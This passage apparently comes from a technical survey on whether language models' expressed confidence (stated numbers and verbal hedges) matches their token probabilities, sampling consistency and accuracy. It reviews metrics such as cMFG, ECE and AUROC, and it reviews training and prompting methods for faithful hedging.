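Models tend to reuse a few confidence values, which makes strict thresholds hard to set. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight values across the whole dataset and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. They saw the same pattern on three other datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kumaran found a more extreme case, in which Gemma 4 31B gave over 98% of its answers on one question set a score of 100.

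Suppose an evaluator wants to keep only Qwen's most confident labels, so that at least 98% of them are right. Discarding the least confident 23.6% leaves an accuracy of 97.9%. The next available threshold discards 39.7%, because all the answers in between have the same stated confidence.

The coarseness of stated numbers can also distort comparisons with token probabilities. A common measure is the area under a curve that shows how accuracy changes as an evaluator discards more answers. Many researchers draw straight lines between the points on this curve, which gives stated numbers credit for thresholds that don't exist. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this method gave an average area of 0.758 for stated numbers and 0.723 for token probabilities. When they used steps, which reflect only the available thresholds, stated numbers fell to 0.713, below token probabilities, which stayed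 at 0.723.

Their remedy combines the two sources of confidence. When a model writes "95", it also gives probabilities to the other digits it might have written. The method averages over them:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units} = d)$$

For example, if the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, the first sum is 88. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, the second is 4.5. The score becomes 92.5 instead of 95.

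On the film reviews, this gave Qwen 630 distinct values instead of eight, and the evaluator could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the labels. Calibration hardly changed, with an average ECE of 0.234 compared with 0.235 for the plain numbers. The method requires token probabilities, so it doesn't work with services that don't provide them.

### Hedges scored by a judge

Nearly all of this evidence concerns numbers or fixed phrases that a model chose on request. In an ordinary answer, a judge has to interpret the model's hedges. In an appendix to *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues compared their judge's decisiveness scores with token-based measures for four models answering PopQA questions.

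They used cMFG, short for conditional mean faithful generation. It averages faithfulness evenly over levels of intrinsic confidence, so that a model can't score well just by being sure of most answers:

$$\text{cMFG} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim U[0,1]}\left[\,F \mid \text{conf} = v\,\right]$$

Here $F$ is the faithfulness of a response and $v$ is a confidence level drawn evenly from 0 to 1. A model that always sounds certain has a faithfulness of $v$ at each level, which averages to 0.5. The results were:

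| Model | Sequence probability, no instruction | Sequence probability, told to hedge | P(True), no instruction | P(True), told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The open models' scores are too low to be possible if every confidence group contains answers. Taken literally, they would mean that the models' wording was far less faithful than if they had sounded certain every time. At confidence level $v$, the lowest possible faithfulness is the smaller of $v$ and $1 - v$, which happens when the wording is at the opposite end of the scale. Averaged evenly over all levels, this minimum is 0.25. With ten groups, as in *MetaFaith*, the average could fall to 0.2 but no lower, which rules out a score of 0.09.

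The confidence scores must instead have been bunched together, leaving some groups empty. This is plausible for sequence probability, since a full-sentence answer can have a probability close to 0 even if the model's confidence in the fact is high. If such an answer sounds certain, its faithfulness is also close to 0. Counting empty groups as zero would lower the average too.

The researchers may also have compared the sequence score with decisiveness on a reversed scale. The appendix defines the score as $1 - P(y \mid x)$, which is high when the model is *unsure*, and doesn't mention converting it before the comparison. If the researchers didn't convert it, a decisive answer with a sequence probability of 0.9 would get a faithfulness of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The definition of P(True) doesn't have this problem, yet its scores are just as low, so a reversed scale can't fully explain the low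 scores.

For these reasons, the table is weak evidence about whether models hedge faithfully. It does show that an evaluator can't put a sequence probability into a faithfulness formula as if it were on the same scale as a hedge. When confidence was measured by repeated sampling instead, the same four models scored between 0.50 and 0.59 without an instruction to hedge. A rank correlation between decisiveness and sequence probability would have avoided the mismatch.

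### Rewording the answer

A good confidence measure should give the answers "1961" and "August 1961" similar scores and "1962" a different one. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten measures, including sequence likelihood, P(True) and stated confidence, on 11 models. They checked how much each score changed when they reworded the prompt, when the answer's wording changed but its meaning didn't, and when its meaning changed.

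Most of the measures were steady under rewording, but their main weakness was that they also changed too little when the answer's meaning changed. Steadiness alone is easy to achieve, because a model that always gives 95% confidence is perfectly steady. The usual metrics don't always reveal this problem. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer to a question the same score, based only on the question's difficulty. The score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it contained no information about the answer itself.

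Kim and Kang found that stated confidence was less steady when they supplied the answers themselves. On TriviaQA, stated confidence in a correct answer was 0.114 higher when they used the dataset's standard form than when they used another accepted form. Across all their datasets, stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one.

The difference between the two studies may come from how familiar the model was with the wording. Xia and colleagues compared answers the model had produced itself, while the alternative forms in Kim and Kang's test were often ones the model wouldn't have used. An evaluator who tidies up an answer before asking for the model's confidence in it could therefore change the result.

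### What token probabilities would add for a judge

When a model answers without reasoning, its token probabilities are better evidence of correctness than its stated confidence, and a judge that sees only the stated number misses them. When Kumaran used both to predict correctness, 42% to 87% of the predictive value came from token probabilities alone, and typically about 2% came from stated confidence alone. Hedges may carry more or less information than stated numbers, but none of these studies tested hedges in the same way.

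A judge given the token probabilities in its prompt would still have to interpret them. A score of 0.15 could reflect real doubt about the answer, or it could mean that the model gave a longer sentence more probability. To tell the difference, the judge would need the full prompt and a record of how often answers with similar scores were right under that prompt. Kim and Kang found that a conversion from token scores to accuracy didn't carry over from one prompt to another.

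Expressed confidence is harder to compare with token probabilities in longer responses. A biography of Obama might contain 30 claims and several hundred token probabilities, and the judge would have to work out which probabilities reflect doubt about a fact and which reflect a choice of words. P(True) could score each claim separately, but only if the evaluator can ask the answering model about every one. If the model reasoned before writing, the probabilities in its final answer apply only to the line of reasoning it followed, so they don't show how often another attempt would have given a different year for the same event.

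## Expressed confidence compared with repeated sampling

The main difficulty with token probabilities is that they measure how likely an answer's exact wording was. Repeated sampling avoids this by comparing what whole answers mean, so most research on faithfulness uses it to estimate intrinsic confidence.

### From 21 answers to one score

Yona and colleagues (2024) set out the procedure that later studies adapted:

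1. The model answers a question once, choosing the likeliest token at each step.
2. A judge model extracts the claim and gives it a decisiveness score.
3. The model answers the same question 20 more times, now drawing its tokens at random.
4. The judge checks whether each new answer contradicts the original claim.
5. The model's confidence in the claim is one minus the share of answers that contradict it.

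Suppose the first answer is "Obama was born in 1961" and 8 of the 20 other answers give a different year. The model's confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. The answer has no hedge, so its decisiveness is 1.0 and its faithfulness is 1 − |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.6. If the model had added "probably", lowering the decisiveness to 0.7, the faithfulness would have been 0.9.

For a response $R$ that makes $N$ claims $A_1, \dots, A_N$, the score averages the gaps:

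$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\,\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\,\bigr|$$

To calculate cMFG from real answers, researchers sort them into ten groups by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average $F$ within each group, and give the ten averages equal weight:

$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\bar{F}_b$$

For a model that never hedges, the group averages run from about 0.05 to 0.95, which gives the familiar 0.5.

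Yona and colleagues (2026) describe 0.5 as the score of a strategy whose decisiveness is independent of confidence. That is true of always sounding certain, but other strategies that ignore confidence do better. If every answer has the same decisiveness $c$, and confidence is spread evenly within the groups, then

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \frac{c^2 + (1-c)^2}{2}$$

| Hedge in every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
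|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "almost certain" | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| "probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "about even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that picked its decisiveness at random between 0 and 1 would score 0.67. Only a score above 0.75 is enough by itself to prove that the hedges carry information about confidence. For lower scores, an evaluator also needs to check whether decisiveness is positively correlated with confidence.

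### Ordinary models

Yona and colleagues (2024) tested three Gemini and two GPT models on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. They wrote no hedges at all, even when their repeated answers disagreed. Here are the results for the largest model from each company:

| Added instruction | Gemini Ultra, PopQA | GPT-4 Turbo, PopQA | Gemini Ultra, search queries | GPT-4 Turbo, search queries |
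|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| be less specific if unsure | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| hedge if unsure | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| hedge if unsure, with examples | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The best score in the study, 0.70, is slightly lower than a model would get by adding "probably" to every answer. The examples helped GPT-4 Turbo on PopQA but erased Gemini Ultra's gain. Plots of individual answers for two of the best combinations showed only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence. The models often hedged consistent answers and stated inconsistent ones with certainty.

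This limits what a judge can infer from these models' answers. If a model never hedges, a judge that reads tone perfectly will give 1.0 both to an answer the model would repeat every time and to one it would repeat only six times in ten.

### More models and better prompts

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, including science questions, school mathematics and tests of whether a question can be answered at all. Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They then tried four short instructions to express uncertainty and kept the best result for each model on each dataset. The averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62, though picking the best result after the fact inflates these figures somewhat. The wording of the instruction made little difference.

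Some of the lowest scores probably reflect gaps in the data. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini both scored 0.00 on a hallucination detection test. That score would require a model to deny every claim it repeats in all samples, or to assert with certainty every claim it never repeats. Empty confidence groups or too few scorable answers are more likely explanations. Two later studies by overlapping teams replaced cMFG partly because it is sensitive to how a model's confidence is distributed.

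Longer prompts did better. In the MetaFaith method, a language model writes a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every question) that tells the answering model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. The most effective version also gives examples of hedges. The researchers also tested prompts with only the hedging advice to find out which part mattered. The table shows cMFG on PopQA.

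| Model | Short instruction | Hedging advice | Hedging advice and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

Human raters preferred the MetaFaith responses to those from the short instruction 83% of the time. But no score in the table is above 0.75, so these gains could come from hedging more often without hedging in the right places. A model that went from never hedging to writing "probably" everywhere would improve from 0.50 to 0.71, a larger gain than most models in the table made.

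### Can better calibration make a model less faithful?

Hedging that improves a model's calibration can lower its faithfulness whenever the model is more consistent than it is accurate. In the extreme case of the model that learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels, the hedges that made it perfectly calibrated cut its faithfulness to 0.2.

*MetaFaith* concludes that existing calibration methods harm faithfulness, but its evidence is mixed. It tested three methods, none of which retrains the model. One of them, temperature scaling, adjusts confidence with a single number fitted on questions with known answers. This method raised cMFG in eight of 16 combinations of model and dataset, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in five.

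The other two methods produced large drops, to between 0.10 and 0.29. One of them, Shifting Attention to Relevance, estimates confidence from token probabilities, giving more weight to the tokens most important to the meaning. It changes how confidence is measured, not how the model words its answers. Its scores, from 0.10 to 0.17, are also below 0.2, the lowest possible score when all ten groups contain answers. They seem to reflect the same mismatch of scales that affected the study's token-probability results. The other method, Fact-and-Reflection, prompts the model to state facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. That could change the wording, but some of its scores were also below 0.2. The conflict between calibration and faithfulness exists in principle, but these results don't show how large it is in practice.

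### Reasoning models

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before its answer, and two attempts at the same question rarely go through the same steps. Gani and colleagues therefore sampled one step at a time. They gave the model the question and all the steps before the one being tested, had it write ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and asked a judge how many were consistent with the original step. They did this for up to 20 steps in each chain of reasoning.

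Step-by-step sampling measures whether a step is stable once the model has reached it. If the model has already written that Obama was two years old when Kennedy was shot, nearly every continuation will put his birth in 1961. If the model started again from the question, it might often get his age wrong. Step-by-step sampling would therefore miss some of the uncertainty that whole-answer sampling can detect.

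The study compared this measure with one based on token probabilities and another that combines token probabilities with the network's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. All three measures assessed the same reasoning. These are the average faithfulness scores over five datasets:

| Model | Token probabilities | Hidden states | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.660 |
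| QwQ-32B | 0.759 | 0.734 | 0.674 |

The measures differed more on whether the wording followed confidence at all. When the researchers ranked whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had an average correlation of 0.631 with the token measure but only 0.104 with sampling. An evaluator would conclude that the models' tone is a fair guide to their confidence when using the token measure, but nearly useless when using sampling.

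The scores in the table are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because they use a revised metric, cMFG\*. It puts equal numbers of answers in each group and weights each group by the width of the confidence range it covers. This avoids empty groups, but it also changes the score a model gets for always sounding certain. If a model's confidence only ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, it scores about 0.75 instead of 0.5 by never hedging, so a cMFG\* of 0.67 could be worse than no hedging.

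The study also compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its hidden-state confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness, measured against hidden-state confidence, fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained model wrote more hesitations and corrections, but these did not correspond to lower confidence, so a judge that took them as signs of doubt would underestimate the model's confidence. Prompts adapted from *MetaFaith* left the reasoning models' average faithfulness about the same.

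### Training models to hedge faithfully

Training has worked better than prompting. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had each model answer each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. For every answer, they measured the share of the other nine that did not contradict it, looked up the matching hedge in a table, and added it to the answer. A share of 0.6, for example, was expressed as "likely", and 0.85 as "very likely". They then fine-tuned each model on its own hedged answers, without marking which were correct.

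In one version, another language model worked the hedge into the sentence, while in the other the researchers appended a stock phrase such as "It is likely." The table shows cMFG on PopQA questions not used in training.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, asked to hedge | Trained, hedge in sentence | Trained, hedge appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
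| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The two OLMo models scored above 0.75 when the hedge was part of the sentence. OLMo 2 13B also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions, so it had not merely memorized hedges for particular PopQA topics. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the version.

Faithful answers can be strange to read. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model wrote, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us," because it would usually give a different name on another attempt. More than half of its PopQA answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", whereas a person who wanted to convey that much doubt would probably write "I don't know".

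The judge's prompt also contained examples based on the same table of hedges that the researchers had used for training. When they trained a model with different phrases, such as "good chance" instead of "quite likely", they changed the judge's examples to match, and the score was 0.80. This shows that a model can learn to use particular hedges for particular levels of its own consistency, and that a judge given matching examples can interpret them. It doesn't show how well a judge would do without those examples.

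*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* reports higher scores with a two-stage method. In the first stage, the model writes a confidence number after each sentence and earns a reward when the number is close to its sampling consistency. It also predicts how faithful its numbers are, and faithful answers count for more in training when that prediction is accurate. In the second stage, a separate language model replaces the numbers with suitable hedges.

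After training on PopQA alone, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using hedges, averaged 0.82 and 0.83 on cMFG\* over ten datasets. With MetaFaith prompts but without this training, GPT-5 averaged 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. Plots for PopQA show that the trained models remained faithful at every level of intrinsic confidence, which a model could not do by always using the same hedge. Models trained with Eikema and colleagues' method averaged only 0.66 and 0.67 in this comparison, which included longer answers and tasks less like PopQA.

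### Hedges with private meanings

All of these scores rely on the usual meanings of hedges such as "probably". A model that used hedges consistently but with different meanings could score badly, even though a judge with a table of those meanings could interpret them correctly.

Liu and Cohan tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*. They told 13 models to use at most one hedge per sentence and measured the sampling consistency of each sentence. The private meaning of a hedge $E$, for one model on one dataset, is the average over the $S$ sentences that contain it:

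$$\text{meaning}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E}\text{conf}(s)$$

If "perhaps" appears in two sentences with consistencies of 0.95 and 0.85, its meaning is their average, 0.9. The study counted only hedges that a model had used at least ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate hedge. These meanings predicted the consistency of new sentences better on the same dataset than on others.

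The researchers also checked whether each model ranked its hedges in the same order on different datasets. The last column shows the correlation after they left out unhedged sentences.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank agreement | Rank agreement, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
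| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, much of the agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. With that difference removed, the ranking of Qwen3 32B's hedges on one dataset barely predicted their ranking on another. Its hedges still had similar values across datasets, which is why its error rose so little. Qwen3 1.7B was an exception, as the ranking of its hedges held across datasets.

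A model can also have low error because its hedges hardly differ in meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges were also among the least distinct. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their meanings was only 8% of the average, or about 0.06 if the average was 0.8. A table that gave every hedge the same value might predict this model's consistency almost as well.

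The meanings of hedges also shifted with the difficulty of the questions. For GPT-5 and several other models, the same hedge accompanied more consistent answers on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.6. A judge that had learned how consistent GPT-5's answers are when it says "probably" on easy science questions would therefore overestimate GPT-5's confidence when it uses the same word on obscure trivia.

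These results make the gains from MetaFaith's prompts look less impressive. When Liu and Cohan gave four of the models a prompt of that kind, the model-specific meanings of their hedges became more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the spread in meanings fell from 29% to 13% of the average. This is consistent with the prompts mostly making models hedge more, though the study did not test this directly.

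Hedges still carry some information. In *“very likely” Means “uncertain”?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues converted models' hedges into numbers using the meanings people give them. The numbers had some discriminative power, even though the models used the phrases differently from people. A judge can therefore treat the presence of a hedge as weak evidence of doubt. The choice between "likely" and "probably" is much weaker evidence, unless developers have trained the model being judged to use the words consistently.

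### How good is sampling as a yardstick?

A low faithfulness score could come from a flaw in the measure instead of the model's wording. A model can also be perfectly faithful and still wrong, if it makes the same mistake on every attempt and states it without hedging.

The confidence score depends on how contradictions are counted. A vague answer such as "Obama was born in the twentieth century" gets a confidence of 1.0 because it is consistent with every year the model might give. An "I don't know" among the samples doesn't contradict the claim either. Suppose 8 of 20 samples contradict the claim, 4 decline to answer and 8 agree. If only contradictions count, confidence is 0.6. Liu and colleagues instead asked whether each sample supported the claim and counted an unclear case as half a contradiction, which would give 0.5.

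**The sampling settings also affect the measured confidence.** The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. In the earlier example, with logits of 2 for "1961" and 1 for "1962", the probability of "1961" is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. The same model could therefore have a measured confidence of 0.73, 0.88 or 1.0. A temperature of 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but evaluators can't set the temperature on OpenAI's current models.

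*MetaFaith* used a temperature of 1 but reports collecting its 20 extra responses by beam search, which looks for the most probable complete texts rather than drawing answers in proportion to their probability. If a model would write "1961" 99% of the time, random sampling will return it almost every time, but a search for 20 different texts has to include some that the model would rarely produce. If those name other years, the model will look less sure than it is. This makes the study's confidence values harder to interpret, though its general finding agrees with studies that used random samples.

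Twenty samples give a rough estimate of how often a model would agree with its first answer. If the true rate is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.11. A model that expressed exactly 60% confidence would still show an average gap of about 0.09 between its stated confidence and the estimate, so its measured faithfulness would be about 0.91 instead of 1. This noise matters less when averaging over 1,000 questions than when judging one response.

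In most of these studies, the same judge model scores how decisive the answer is and decides which samples contradict it. The checks on the second task are encouraging but small. Yona and colleagues labeled 100 examples and found a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's confidence scores. Eikema and colleagues found that GPT-5 judged 92 of 100 pairs correctly. If GPT-5 erred equally often in both directions, a claim that the answering model's samples never contradict would get a confidence of 0.92, and one that they always contradict would get 0.08.

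A judge's own knowledge could also make a model look more faithful than it is. False answers tend to be less consistent across repeated samples, and the judges that Belem and colleagues tested in 2024 read the same hedge as less certain when the claim was false. With such a judge, a model that wrote "probably" every time could still seem to match its wording to its confidence. Hiding the claim from the judge that reads the hedge should also reduce this problem.

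Sampling may also miss information that a model's stated confidence contains. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With a moderate number of samples, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than consistency across samples did. Combining the two signals from two samples worked better than using either alone with many more. So when a reasoning model's stated confidence disagrees with its sampled answers, the stated confidence may be the better evidence.

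### Reading uncertainty from inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for uncertainty in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, sorted questions by how uncertain a model's answers sounded. They took the average activations for the questions with the most hedged answers and subtracted the average for those with the least hedged, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Adding this direction to the model's activations as it wrote made its answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound surer.

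They then compared how uncertain the answers sounded with semantic entropy, another measure based on sampling. Semantic entropy is zero when all the sampled answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. If models hedged faithfully, the two kinds of uncertainty would rise together. The average correlation over three sets of factual questions was only 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 for Mistral 7B and 0.32 for Qwen2.5 7B, but 0.60 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

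Some of the mismatch comes from refusals. A model that answers "I don't know" on all 20 attempts is behaving reasonably, but it sounds very unsure while its semantic entropy is zero. This probably helps explain why Llama 3.1 8B's correlation was only 0.05 on PopQA, where it refused 43% of the questions.

The researchers also used the direction to correct the models' tone. When a model seemed likely to give a false answer, they added it in proportion to how far the model's semantic entropy exceeded its expressed uncertainty. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average correlation from 0.34 to 0.55 and cut the share of confident false answers from 32% to 22%. Refusals rose from 19% to 28%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. The model's tone could change a good deal with only a small loss of correct answers, which supports treating expressed and intrinsic confidence as separate quantities.

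A judge model's scores determined which answers counted as hedged, so this check is not fully independent, though a different way of finding the direction gave similar results. Ji and colleagues also trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict both kinds of uncertainty from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. An evaluator with access to the model's weights could use such probes instead of drawing 20 samples for every answer. But the probes were trained on judge scores and sampled answers, so they would reproduce any systematic errors in that data.

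## Expressed confidence compared with correct answers

Even perfectly faithful wording can mislead if the model is wrong, so measuring calibration requires an answer key. The evaluator reads a confidence score from each response, marks the response right or wrong, and calculates ECE and AUROC over the whole set.

### Wording scored against an answer key

Tao and colleagues compared expressed confidence with correctness for ten models on SimpleQA. Their mapper scored the confidence expressed in the wording, and GPT-5-mini marked the answers against the key. The marking prompt accepted hedged answers that contained the right fact and nothing that contradicted it, which should reduce the penalty that some judges impose on hedging. The mapper is built on a very small language model that could probably answer few SimpleQA questions, so its scores should mostly reflect tone.

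Each model answered once with a plain prompt and once with an added instruction to hedge if uncertain.

| Model | AUROC, plain | AUROC, told to hedge | ECE, plain | ECE, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.542 | 0.196 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.484 | 0.342 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.694 | 0.797 | 0.614 | 0.326 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.700 | 0.434 |
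| Qwen3 235B | 0.510 | 0.697 | 0.297 | 0.193 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.504 | 0.659 | 0.727 | 0.542 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.717 | 0.502 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.497 | 0.573 | 0.578 | 0.431 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.474 | 0.562 | 0.663 | 0.630 |
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.471 | 0.467 |

With the plain prompt, the wording of seven of the ten models was only about as good as chance for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.55. The instruction to hedge improved AUROC and ECE for every model, but by very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE fell by almost two-thirds, while GPT-5's hardly changed.

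GPT-5's result may partly reflect how little it reasoned. Tao and colleagues compared its minimal reasoning setting with the default, which added about 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question. They found that the added reasoning made its wording substantially more reliable under both prompts. The smaller GPT-5 models in the table used the minimal setting. If GPT-5's row did too, it understates how reliable the model's hedges can be in normal use.

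### How refusals change the scores

The two measures treat refusals differently, and this can make a model that never hedges look informative. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, refuses 40 and answers the other 60 with complete certainty, getting 30 right. Among the 60 answers, confidence says nothing about correctness, so the AUROC is 0.5. Tao and colleagues instead count each refusal as an answer with zero confidence. If it also counts as incorrect, there are 30 correct answers and 70 incorrect ones. A correct answer then outranks the 40 refusals and ties with the 30 wrong answers:

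$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{40 + 0.5 \times 30}{70} \approx 0.79$$

This is reasonable, since a refusal warns the reader. But the 0.79 comes entirely from refusing, not from choosing between "probably" and "certainly". Refusals may also explain why GPT-5-mini's AUROC with the plain prompt was 0.759 on SimpleQA but only 0.543 on NQ-Open and 0.567 on PopQA. SimpleQA is much harder for it, so it may have refused more often there.

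ECE leaves out refusals. In the example it is 0.5, because the 60 answers sound 100% sure and half of them are right. Counting the refusals as zero confidence would lower it to 0.3. An evaluator who compares the ECE of a cautious model with that of one that always answers is therefore comparing them on different sets of questions.

### Hedges against other sources of confidence

The study ran the same test with stated numbers and with semantic uncertainty, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning. Eight of the ten models have results for every method on SimpleQA, and their averages are:

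| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, plain prompt | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Wording, told to hedge | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Stated number | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Semantic uncertainty | 0.73 | 0.37 |

On average, hedges that models were asked to give separated right from wrong answers as well as numerical confidence ratings did, and the hedges were better calibrated. Sampling did better than both but took much more compute.

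Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges had an AUROC of 0.818, but its numerical confidence ratings were no better than chance, at 0.492. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.528 for hedges and 0.723 for numerical ratings. A good result for one form of expressed confidence therefore doesn't imply a good result for the other, even within the same model.

Perplexity, which is computed from token probabilities, was available only for the open models. It ranked correct answers above incorrect ones much more reliably than the models' hedges did, with AUROCs of 0.712 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.783 for Qwen3 235B. But the token probabilities were further from the actual accuracy than the hedges were, with ECEs of 0.691 and 0.434.

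Training can make a model hedge by default. Tao and colleagues measured how consistently Qwen3-8B answered 200 SimpleQA questions, then fine-tuned it on correct answers worded to match that consistency. With the plain prompt, fine-tuning raised its AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.501 to 0.733 and lowered its ECE from 0.440 to 0.284. The gains were much smaller on the remaining SimpleQA questions, where AUROC rose from 0.479 to 0.577 and ECE stayed above 0.75.

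### What human readers can tell

People make a useful benchmark for a text-only judge, because they also have to work from the words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants a question and a model's explanation of its answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from TriviaQA. (UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.)

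In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations the models had written without instructions about confidence. The table compares the AUROC of the readers' estimates with that of the models' token-based confidence.

| Answering model | Questions | Model's confidence | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MMLU | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | MMLU | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 0.781 | 0.592 |

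Readers did only slightly better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by trusting the model too much. The study's printed formula gives no credit for ties. If the researchers used it as printed, it would understate the readers' scores, because people tend to reuse round numbers, which creates ties.

The readers resemble a judge that can't check the facts, because they had little knowledge of their own. When they answered the MMLU questions themselves with the model's help, they chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of those questions.

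A second experiment with another 179 people shows that the weakness was mainly in the text. The researchers had the models write each explanation at three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and three lengths. GPT-3.5's explanations had a median length of 115 words in the long version, 34 in the short version and 9 in the version with only the hedge and the answer. Readers could interpret doubt when a model expressed it, since their confidence closely followed the hedges.

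Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at spotting errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the hedge alone, a gap too small to be evidence of a real effect. A judge meant to imitate human readers should therefore score a long explanation as sounding more confident, but one meant to estimate whether an answer is right should give no credit for the extra length.

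Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that hedges appropriately by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's own confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. The researchers had to choose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence, but report that changing them had little effect on the results.

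### Scoring a reader's forecasts

Longer texts are harder to score, because they make many claims and a reader may need to combine several of them to answer a question. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) proposes scoring what a reader can predict with the text instead of scoring the text itself. The procedure has three steps:

1. A model writes a long text, $z$.
2. A reader uses the text to answer a related question, $x$, by giving probabilities to the possible answers.
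3. The evaluator compares the reader's probabilities with the correct answers over many questions.

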